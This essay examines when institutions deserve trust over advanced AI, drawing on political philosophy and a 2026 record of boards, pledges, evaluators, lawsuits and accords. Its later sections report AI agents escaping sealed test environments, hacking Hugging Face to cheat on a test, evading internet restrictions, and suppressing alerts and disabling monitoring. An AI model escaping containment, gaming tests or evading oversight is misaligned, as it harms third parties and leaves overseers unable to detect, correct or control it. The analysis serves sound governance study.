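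Even if open models are eight months behind the best closed ones, that lag is short, so a coup would have to rely on abilities that most of the world would soon have too. But an open model is of little use without computers to run it. A university might run a few hundred copies of a model while the company ahead of it runs a million copies of a better one. Concentration of computing power therefore matters more than the lag, at least for plans that need a large workforce. Many of the best open models also come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and those companies or their government could stop the releases.

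### Could a short lead become a lasting one?

So far, faster progress has not kept the leading company ahead. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and companies repeatedly overtook one another during roughly that later period. But human researchers did most of the research for much of that time. If AI systems took it over, the leader could stay ahead, because the company with the best AI would also have the best researchers.

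Suppose two companies are two months apart and both improve by 15 points a year, so the leader is 2.5 points ahead. The leader's systems then become good enough to make research ten times faster, and the other company reaches the same level two months later. In those two months, the leader gains 25 points, which would have taken 20 months at the old rate. This 25-point gain is slightly larger than the gap between the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 13 months later.

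If the second company's research now speeds up just as much, it will stay 25 points behind but still only two months behind. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses those two months to do something its rival cannot undo, such as disabling the rival's computers, gaining a monopoly from the government or building weapons that nobody can resist. The leader might also extend its lead by releasing nothing, since followers today learn a lot from published research and from the leaders' public models.

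There are good reasons to doubt that two months would be enough. AI research needs computers to run experiments, and thinking faster doesn't produce more chips. Easy discoveries may run out, which would let the follower catch up. Weapons and factories take time to build even with perfect designs. JS Denain and Anson Ho argue in a July 2026 Epoch AI essay that predictions about automated research often don't account for how hard futuristic technology is to build. This is a strong objection to the idea that a clever enough program could quickly conquer the world, but it applies less to a coup inside one country, where a president or a general already has weapons and may need only loyal machines to use them.

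Outsiders might also not know that a dangerous lead existed. Epoch AI can rank a model only after someone has published test results for it, and a company that had automated its research would have commercial reasons to keep its best system to itself, as well as illegitimate political ones.

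## When is trust in an institution warranted?

If outsiders can't tell how far ahead a company is or what it plans to do with its lead, they have to decide on other grounds whether to trust it. Philosophers and political theorists have long discussed the same problem in the case of rulers, officials and even babysitters.

### Trust and reliance

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust someone is to depend on their good will towards you. You can rely on someone without depending on their good will if their habits, fears or wish for money will make them act as you need. For example, customers can rely on a shopkeeper to guard the food against poisoners because he cares about his profits. They may also trust him to want them unharmed.

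By Baier's definition, Patel relies on the US government without trusting it, since he sets its motives aside. Nobody can trust techno-capital in this sense, because it is a process and has no good will. People can only rely on it, which is reasonable if they know what makes it benefit them and have reason to think this will continue.

Baier also describes trust as putting a particular thing in someone's care. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well, because the parents asked him only to look after the child. An AI company that people use for advice would make the same mistake if it began steering their votes for their own good.

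Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, based trust on interests. On his account, I trust you if I think you value our relationship and therefore have reasons of your own to look after my interests. For example, I might trust my dentist because I think she wants me to come back. Hardin concluded that most citizens of large modern countries can't trust their governments, because they can't know enough about officials' interests.

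Paul Faulkner disagrees with Hardin about this in *Finding trust in government* (2018). If a friend has agreed to meet you in a café, you expect them to come partly because they ought to, knowing that you are waiting. Similarly, Faulkner thinks citizens can expect officials to do their duty without calculating anyone's interests. This is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "trust", but Faulkner accepts that people often don't do what they ought to. Hardin's question about interests is more useful for anyone deciding whether to leave the future to an institution.

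Trust as Hardin describes it lasts only while both sides value the relationship. Henry Farrell argues in *Trust and interests* (2007) that powerful people mostly have little interest in being trustworthy towards weaker ones unless an outside party can punish them. He adds that some may be noble enough to behave well anyway, but "you wouldn't want to count on it".

In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), Onora O'Neill complained that public debate is mostly about how to increase trust. She cited a 2007 poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, compared with 18% for journalists. Such polls measure attitudes, which can be mistaken. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted a vaccine that would have protected their children from measles. O'Neill thinks we should aim to trust those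 who are trustworthy and no one else. This is difficult because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. An AI company's popularity with its users is therefore weak evidence that it deserves their trust.

### Removing rulers and dividing power

*The open society and its enemies revisited* (Popper, 1988) argues that political theory should ask how people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. Popper wants this to replace Plato's question of who should rule, which Plato answered by saying the best people should. Modern democracies let a majority dismiss the government peacefully. Popper's case rests on how bad it is to live under a dictatorship that nobody can remove without violence, and he doesn't claim that majorities are usually right. He thinks even a benevolent dictator would take away everyone else's responsibility.

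Popper's question suits the long-run future because people who disagree deeply about which values should guide it can still agree that they should be able to dismiss whoever is in charge.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution, James Madison argued for further protection between elections. He thought each branch of government should be independent, with as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others or setting their pay. Officials should also have personal reasons to defend the powers of their office. As he put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." A senator who enjoys being important will resist a president who tries to ignore the Senate, even if the senator cares little about liberty.

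Popper's and Madison's views conflict somewhat. Popper preferred two-party systems because voters then know whom to blame, whereas in a coalition each party can say its partners forced it to act. Dividing power, as Madison recommended, makes abuse harder, but it can also make it harder to dismiss anyone for a failure. If a company builds a harmful AI system, an agency approves it and a ministry buys it, each can blame the other two.

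In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit holds that unchecked power is a wrong even when its holder is kind. He asks us to imagine that every door in front of us is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes. Even if he never does, we go through only because he lets us. Roman writers likewise thought that a slave with a kind master was still unfree. Pettit calls being subject to such power "domination" and defines freedom as its absence.

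In the magazine *Persuasion*, Pettit gives an example from the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax that American colonists hated, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes as it wished. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Republicanism* (2003), reports a contemporary's complaint that a government with the power to take one penny from the colonists also had the power to take their last.

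### A company that could overrule everyone

Suppose a company builds AI systems that would let it overrule any government, court or rival. The company is benevolent, and for twenty years it never uses this power. People vote, trade and worship as they please. On Pettit's view they are still not free, because everything they do depends on the company's continued goodwill.

People under this company's power have lost something even if it never interferes with them, and some of the loss is practical. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A legislator drafting a tax on the company might well weaken the bill without being asked, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never interfered. Its record is also poor evidence of benevolence, since a company that would crush serious opposition behaves the same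 way until it meets some. And a new chief executive would inherit the power but might not show the same restraint.

Suppose the company's restraint were certain and everyone knew it. The practical reasons would disappear, leaving only the claim that dependence is wrong in itself. The philosopher Thomas Simpson objects that if the ability to interfere is enough for domination, nobody can ever be free, because the rest of the population could join forces against any individual. Pettit replies that people could gather such broad support only for complaints against the government. This is too hopeful, since majorities have often joined forces against minorities. But Pettit could give a better reply from his own account, in which domination is a matter of degree and depends partly on how difficult interference would be. Millions of people would have to organise to crush one person, while the company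 would only have to instruct a machine.

Pettit's claim holds, but it is easy to exaggerate. A kind master is much better than a cruel one, and people should prefer this benevolent company if the only alternative were a ruthless one. But its kindness isn't a reason to leave things as they are. A company that really meant well would want to give someone else irrevocable power to stop it.

### Six conditions

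These arguments suggest six conditions that outsiders could check without having to read anyone's mind.

An institution should consider the interests of everyone it affects. Madison thought a large republic would protect minorities because it would contain so many different interests that an unjust majority could rarely form. But this helps only groups that already have some political power. In 1790 about 700,000 people in the United States, nearly a fifth of the population, were slaves, and the Constitution gave their owners' states extra seats in Congress on their account. One test is whether each affected group, or someone with a duty to represent it, can get a decision changed. But animals and future people can't choose a representative, so whoever speaks for them gains power in their name. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies and make recommendations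 but can't overrule them. This leaves the commissioner little power to misuse, but it also lets public bodies ignore the advice.

People should be able to remove whoever holds power. An outsider can ask who could do it tomorrow, and whether anyone ever has. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises the worry that voters may replace a government that believes in democracy with one that doesn't. Popper answered that no majority, however large, should have the right to abolish the rules for dismissing governments, but somebody still has to enforce that limit. Elections also don't suit every office. Pettit would appoint judges, official statisticians and the people who run elections, because candidates for these jobs would have reason to please their supporters. They could still be removed for misconduct, as long as the people they might rule against didn't make the decision.

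To warrant trust, an institution should let people find its errors and undo them. O'Neill warns that monitoring can distort an institution's work, as when schools focus on test scores at the expense of education. Monitoring can also produce evidence that outsiders don't understand, such as the long consent forms that patients sign without following them. An AI company could publish 300 pages of test results that are similarly hard to follow. A good check is whether an outsider could notice a mistake and get it reversed before the damage became permanent. Some errors, such as the release of a deadly virus, can't be undone, so an institution must get permission before taking that kind of risk.

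Monitoring has another drawback. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of trust, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. O'Neill notes that public trust generally fell over decades in which accountability increased, though she doesn't show that one caused the other. But distrust can be useful. Hardin's *Liberal distrust* (2002) argues that liberalism began with distrust, and that the main purpose of the American constitution was to restrict government. It seems reasonable to accept some loss of good will in order to discover a catastrophic mistake in time.

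A trustworthy institution should still have incentives to treat people well once it no longer needs them. Automation could remove some of the reasons governments and companies now have to treat workers well, so it matters what they would lose by mistreating people who had no work to withhold. An election defeat or a court order would count, if somebody could enforce it. A critic might say that this assumes the worst of everyone, and that treating decent people as if they act only for gain can make them more selfish. It may also be possible to build AI systems that care about people whatever their incentives, which would be better than any incentive. But nobody can yet verify an AI system's values, so incentives are easier to check for now.

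Whoever checks an institution should not depend on it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts. Madison's rule about appointments and pay addresses this kind of dependence, but AI adds new kinds. A regulator that uses a company's own AI model to read the company's reports may be as compromised as Andersen was.

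A watchdog should still answer to someone, because otherwise it would itself be an unchecked power. The checks should form a circle, in which courts restrain the government, the legislature can remove judges, and voters can replace legislators. Madison also accepted that other branches could appoint judges, because choosing them requires expertise and, he argued, a job for life soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever gave it to them.

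Finally, rivals should not be able to gain by dropping the other five conditions. Otherwise an institution that meets them will either lose to one that doesn't or stop meeting them itself. If one company delays a model for six months of outside testing and a rival skips the tests, the rival may take its customers. But an authority strong enough to stop every rival from cheating would be very hard to remove. Such an authority may be unnecessary, though, if meeting the conditions is itself an advantage. If democracy makes countries richer, as Acemoglu and colleagues estimate, a government has less to gain by abolishing elections, at least while growth still depends on people's work.

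All of these conditions need people to enforce them, so Carlsmith's point that liberal rules depend on the character of citizens applies to each one. Pettit similarly writes that law can't prevent domination unless people are brave, defiant and cooperative enough to use it. In January 2001, for example, Vice-President Al Gore presided over the session of Congress that confirmed his own defeat, and he rejected objections from members of his own party. Rival interests can, as Madison hoped, make up for "the defect of better motives" in some officials, but probably not in a government where nearly everyone would rather win than keep the rules. Character is too hard to measure to be a good seventh condition, but how people behave after losing is useful evidence of it.

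### Competition, a democratic state and an AI company

The table applies the conditions to institutions as they generally work today, except in the row on good conduct, which is about a future where machines do most of the work. The table describes how the institutions are set up, and they may behave better or worse in practice.

| Condition | Open competition | A democratic state | An AI company |
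|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everyone it affects | Partly: buyers count in proportion to their money | Partly: citizens vote, but foreigners, animals and future people can't | Partly: investors and customers count, and others depend on the law |
| People can remove whoever holds power | Partly: firms can fail, but nobody can dismiss the process | Yes: voters can dismiss the government | Partly: a board or shareholders can dismiss managers, but the public can't |
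| People can find and undo errors | Partly: losses expose bad products, but not harm to outsiders | Partly: courts and the press expose many errors, but secrecy hides others | Partly: it can withdraw a model it hosts, but outsiders see little of its internal work |
| Good conduct still pays | No: firms would follow whoever had money | Uncertain: people would have votes but little else to bargain with | Uncertain: it depends on the law and on who its customers are |
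| Checks are independent | No: competition relies on a state to enforce rules | Mostly: courts and voters can act against the government | Weak: the company often chooses and pays those who test its systems |
| Rivals can't gain by dropping these conditions | No: nothing stops them | Partly: treaties and alliances help, but no one can bind every state | No: a less careful company may get ahead |

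Adding up the answers would be misleading, because failing one condition can undo the benefit of meeting another. For example, shareholders' right to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if he controls most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

The democratic state warrants more trust than markets or AI companies, mainly because voters can dismiss the government. It also provides many of the checks on the other two, through courts, regulators and competition law, so anyone who trusts them is partly trusting a state. If the state no longer had reason to treat people well, markets and companies would also lose much of what restrains them.

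### Perfection or the best alternative

Probably no institution in history has met all six conditions. Venice came close to meeting some of them. From 1268 it chose its doge, or head of state, through alternating rounds of lotteries and votes, which made it hard for any family to fix the result. In 1355 its councils executed a doge, Marino Faliero, for plotting to seize full power. The republic lasted about a thousand years. But from around 1300 only a closed group of noble families had a say in government. Its rules also could not restrain Napoleon, to whom Venice surrendered in 1797.

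Modern democracies give many more people a vote than earlier governments did, though Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. But every large democracy so far has needed its citizens' work, so it is untested whether one would govern well if it did not.

Institutions with narrow tasks have come closer to warranting trust. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, so a country gained little by refusing to join. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising. Measurements in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The monitors did not depend on the polluters, and there was time to correct the problem. But the treaty covered a small group of chemicals that industry could replace. A country or company that broke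 an agreement on advanced AI might gain far more.

If nobody has met all six conditions, requiring all six means trusting nobody. Popper claimed only that dismissal by majority vote was "the best so far invented". Madison conceded that the US constitution might not fit his principles perfectly, but argued that the state constitutions were far worse. For most decisions, comparing an institution with the alternatives is the right standard, since somebody has to govern in the meantime and people can change their minds later.

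When a decision is permanent, waiting is also an alternative. Suppose that giving permanent control to the best institution available has an 80% chance of going well, and that ten years of reform would raise this to 90% but carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. Waiting then has an 85.5% chance of going well (0.95 × 0.9), so people should wait, even though no better institution exists yet. If the chance of catastrophe were 15%, waiting would have only a 76.5% chance, and they should hand over control now. Nobody knows the real numbers, but being better than every existing rival is not enough to justify permanent control. People should ask much more of a government they could never remove than the mediocrity they can reasonably tolerate in one they can dismiss.

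## How have companies and governments handled advanced AI so far?

A right to dismiss whoever is in charge protects people only if somebody can use it. Events at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tested this in 2023. Since then, AI companies and governments have also built a record on several other kinds of checks.

### Boards with the power to say no

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it later set up a business to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept legal control. The board had a duty to make advanced AI benefit humanity, but none to enrich investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

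Altman was back within five days. No one had legally overruled the board, but more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might well have collapsed without Altman. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats.

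The employees won because OpenAI needed them. Being needed has protected ordinary people from governments and employers, but in this case it protected a chief executive from the board, which alone had the right to remove him. If AI systems did most of the research, a board could dismiss a chief executive without fearing a walkout. But a chief executive who controlled those systems could also ignore the staff, so it would matter a great deal who controlled access to them.

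In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit stayed in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to oppose the change, and used this leverage to obtain 20 concessions. Directors of the new company may not consider stockholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the nonprofit alone can appoint and remove those directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model.

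These commitments are firmer than a company policy because OpenAI made them to law officers who can take it to court. Their weakness is the overlap between the boards. At the time of the change, the nonprofit and the company had the same directors except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, so the nonprofit's directors could not have replaced the company's board without mostly dismissing themselves. Delaware therefore required at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board within a year, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

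In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a critic, Weissman, calls the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit "illusory" because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the business. Its board did try in 2023, but the attempt's failure supports his conclusion. Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the restructuring, still thinks the new structure contradicts OpenAI's charitable purpose, but its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls it a substantial improvement on what the company first proposed.

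Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company who can appoint a majority of its directors. The trust's powers are legally binding, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change them without the trustees' consent. Such a supermajority would be hard to organise over a minor disagreement, but easier if the trustees threatened to make all the stockholders much poorer, which is when an independent trust would matter most. So far the trustees have mainly chosen directors, and outsiders can't tell how they would do in a fight like the one at OpenAI.

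### Promises to stop

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy and promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. It no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company's board could make this change after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no outsider had a vote.

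Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the change. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the world may be less safe. But this is the problem of rivals gaining by dropping their standards, and a pledge with an exception for close races offers little protection when AI companies are usually in one. The episode also shows that a voluntary policy does little to bind the company that wrote it, since people who relied on the pledge had no way to enforce it.

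OpenAI did stop, but only after a group of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a sealed test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software weakness. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, apparently to cheat on a test of their hacking skills.

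On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training, and OpenAI paused further work on its most capable models. According to press reports, it then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to the tasks and systems it was authorised to work on.

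OpenAI gave up valuable time against its competitors by pausing. The median leading model has stayed on top for only about seven weeks, so a two-week pause is a significant part of a company's time in the lead, and Anthropic and Google both announced new models that September. OpenAI's conduct is therefore evidence that a company in a race can sometimes stop. But no regulator ordered the pauses, and OpenAI alone decided how long they would last and what it had to fix before resuming.

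Outsiders also depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites, according to the court complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The breach involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks after the breach and seven weeks after it told the public about Hugging Face.

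It isn't clear how much of that delay to blame on OpenAI. The company may not have known about the breach until it reviewed its old records, which it started doing after the July attack. That would be worrying too, because if OpenAI had noticed in June that its models were getting into other people's computers, it would have had several weeks to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. The Australian government couldn't protect anyone affected until September, because the only check on the incident was the company's own monitoring. OpenAI has since reported that agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and disable some of that monitoring.

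Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic's Claude models also got out of test environments that were meant to be sealed and entered outside organisations' systems.

### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. AI company staff also argued for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is not binding, but employees who are hard to replace can embarrass their employers or leave.

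Anthropic committed to the first of Amodei's three proposals without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it by giving evaluators "employee-like access". The promise mattered because outsiders had usually tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and benefits if companies agree, but its point about timing is correct.

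The two companies soon began to bargain over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

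Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is paying for the work and that the two companies already run a business group together. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they are assessing. Enron's auditor had the same kind of conflict of interest. Accenture depends much less on Anthropic than a small firm would, but it still has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

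A more convincing step followed on 15 October, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR had also investigated the Hugging Face attack.

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees at large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers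 to the authorities or to certain managers, but it doesn't clearly cover staff who talk to a private evaluator. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators could lose their best source of information, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
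|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they are training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run, and how well monitoring works | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
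| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices from early December and can read the models' raw reasoning, which customers don't normally see. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI can also refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce writes its own report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

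*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations assessing OpenAI seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be brought in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

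Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible organisations when nobody forced it to choose any, but he says that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He quotes another of Apollo's conditions, which is that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

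The right to describe what they couldn't see is probably the most valuable thing the evaluators obtained, because it lets readers judge how far to trust a reassuring report. The most serious restriction is on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can test at least one of them but can't publish the results. The public would therefore learn least about the systems that could give a company a decisive lead.

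The evaluators can't halt a release themselves, but Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can do so under the commitments OpenAI made to the two states. So an outsider could discover a danger and report it to people who have the power to act and no duty to protect profits. Nobody has yet shown in public that this works when a lot of money is at stake.

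### When a company refused the government

Anthropic tried to restrain the US government's use of its AI model, Claude. The defence department was using Claude and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits in its terms, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let him bar its products from the department's contracts.

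Anthropic had announced the weaker version of its scaling policy the week before, so within a few days it dropped one safety commitment and accepted a large loss to keep another. OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said also excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. This gave the department another supplier, which made it easier to punish Anthropic for refusing.

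Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August a federal judge in California struck one down. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the judge found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and the paper notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases.

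The Washington judges were interpreting a broader law, which covers "any person", whereas the statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The majority held that the broader law doesn't require bad intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found this fear reasonable.

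The judges also agreed that the department had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, but they treated this as a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. This is troubling even if the department was right about the risk, because these steps exist to let a supplier respond before it loses the business.

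In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

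Both sides have a case. Voters elect the government, not Anthropic, to run the armed forces. A general can't plan around a supplier that might object halfway through an operation, and the department is free to buy from somebody else. But the department also used its power over other contractors to keep Anthropic's products out of their work for the military, which goes further than declining to renew a contract.

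The dispute also bears on who could stop a government that gave illegal orders. The Soviet coup of 1991 failed partly because armed men refused to attack, and a machine that refuses some orders could be a similar check. The appeals court accepted the possibility of refusal as a reason to exclude a supplier, though it did not rule that AI systems must obey illegal orders. Companies that want military contracts therefore have a stronger incentive to build systems that never refuse. The checks in this dispute were a contract term, which the government could punish the company for, and the courts, which were divided.

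### Laws, lawsuits and an accord

The European Union has the strongest AI law now in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of its AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.2 billion. A company that objects must persuade the EU's courts. But the powers are only a few months old, so they are better evidence of what European governments are willing to put in law than of what they will do to a large American company that resists.

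In the United States, the states have passed most AI laws. California's frontier AI law, which also protects whistleblowers, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed AI laws, including one against discriminatory uses of AI in hiring.

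A 72-hour rule would help prevent a delay like Australia's ten-week wait if a company knew of a breach and would otherwise keep quiet. But the 72 hours start only when the developer learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one occurred, so a company with poor monitoring could take months to report a breach and still comply. The reports also go to officials in New York, who would have to pass the warning on to whoever was affected.

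California relied on much older kinds of law when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents and blames a culture that puts growth before safety. The figure comes from OpenAI's reports of losing control of agents during tests, so it doesn't mean 80 separate hacks. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

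The fines would hardly matter to OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it names two OpenAI organisations. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000. By comparison, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. A court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum, but the state's other demands are more important. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works. OpenAI would have to obey such an order unless a higher court overruled it.

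Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman over harm to users, including children. Its attorney general called the case the first of its kind by a state in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. California's attorney general is a Democrat and Florida's is a Republican, so officials from both parties have been willing to take on AI companies.

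The federal government has mostly relied on persuasion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can take a company to court for breaking it. Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

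The accord has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its November programme as support for its commitments under the accord. But OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, which suggests to Mowshowitz that the company would like people to judge it by the easier standard.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also investigating the AI industry. Unlike the accord, its investigation could lead to binding orders, because the commission can demand documents and sue. Congress designed the commission to be independent of the president, but Trump dismissed two of its commissioners in 2025, so companies on good terms with the White House may have less to fear from it.

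The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Such a channel is useful if an AI system attacks something important and the victim suspects a foreign government. It doesn't limit what either country builds, and either can stop talking at any time. No court or agency has authority over both countries, so even a treaty would depend on each side's ability to detect cheating and respond to it.

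### Did anyone stop in time?

Someone inclined to trust these institutions can cite several cases. OpenAI gave up time and a product when it could have carried on. Anthropic lost government business rather than drop its limits on surveillance and weapons. Two attorneys general changed the governing structure of one of the world's most valuable private companies, and a judge told the defence department that it had broken the law. These cases are evidence against the idea that competition has already made restraint impossible.

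The less favourable reading is that most of this restraint was voluntary and came after harm. OpenAI's first pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face, as did the promises about evaluators and the White House accord. Defenders could reply that safety rules usually follow accidents, and that aviation became very safe because investigators studied crashes and regulators made airlines act on the findings. But airlines don't get to decide whether investigators may interview the crew, and a single plane crash can't do lasting damage to a whole civilisation.

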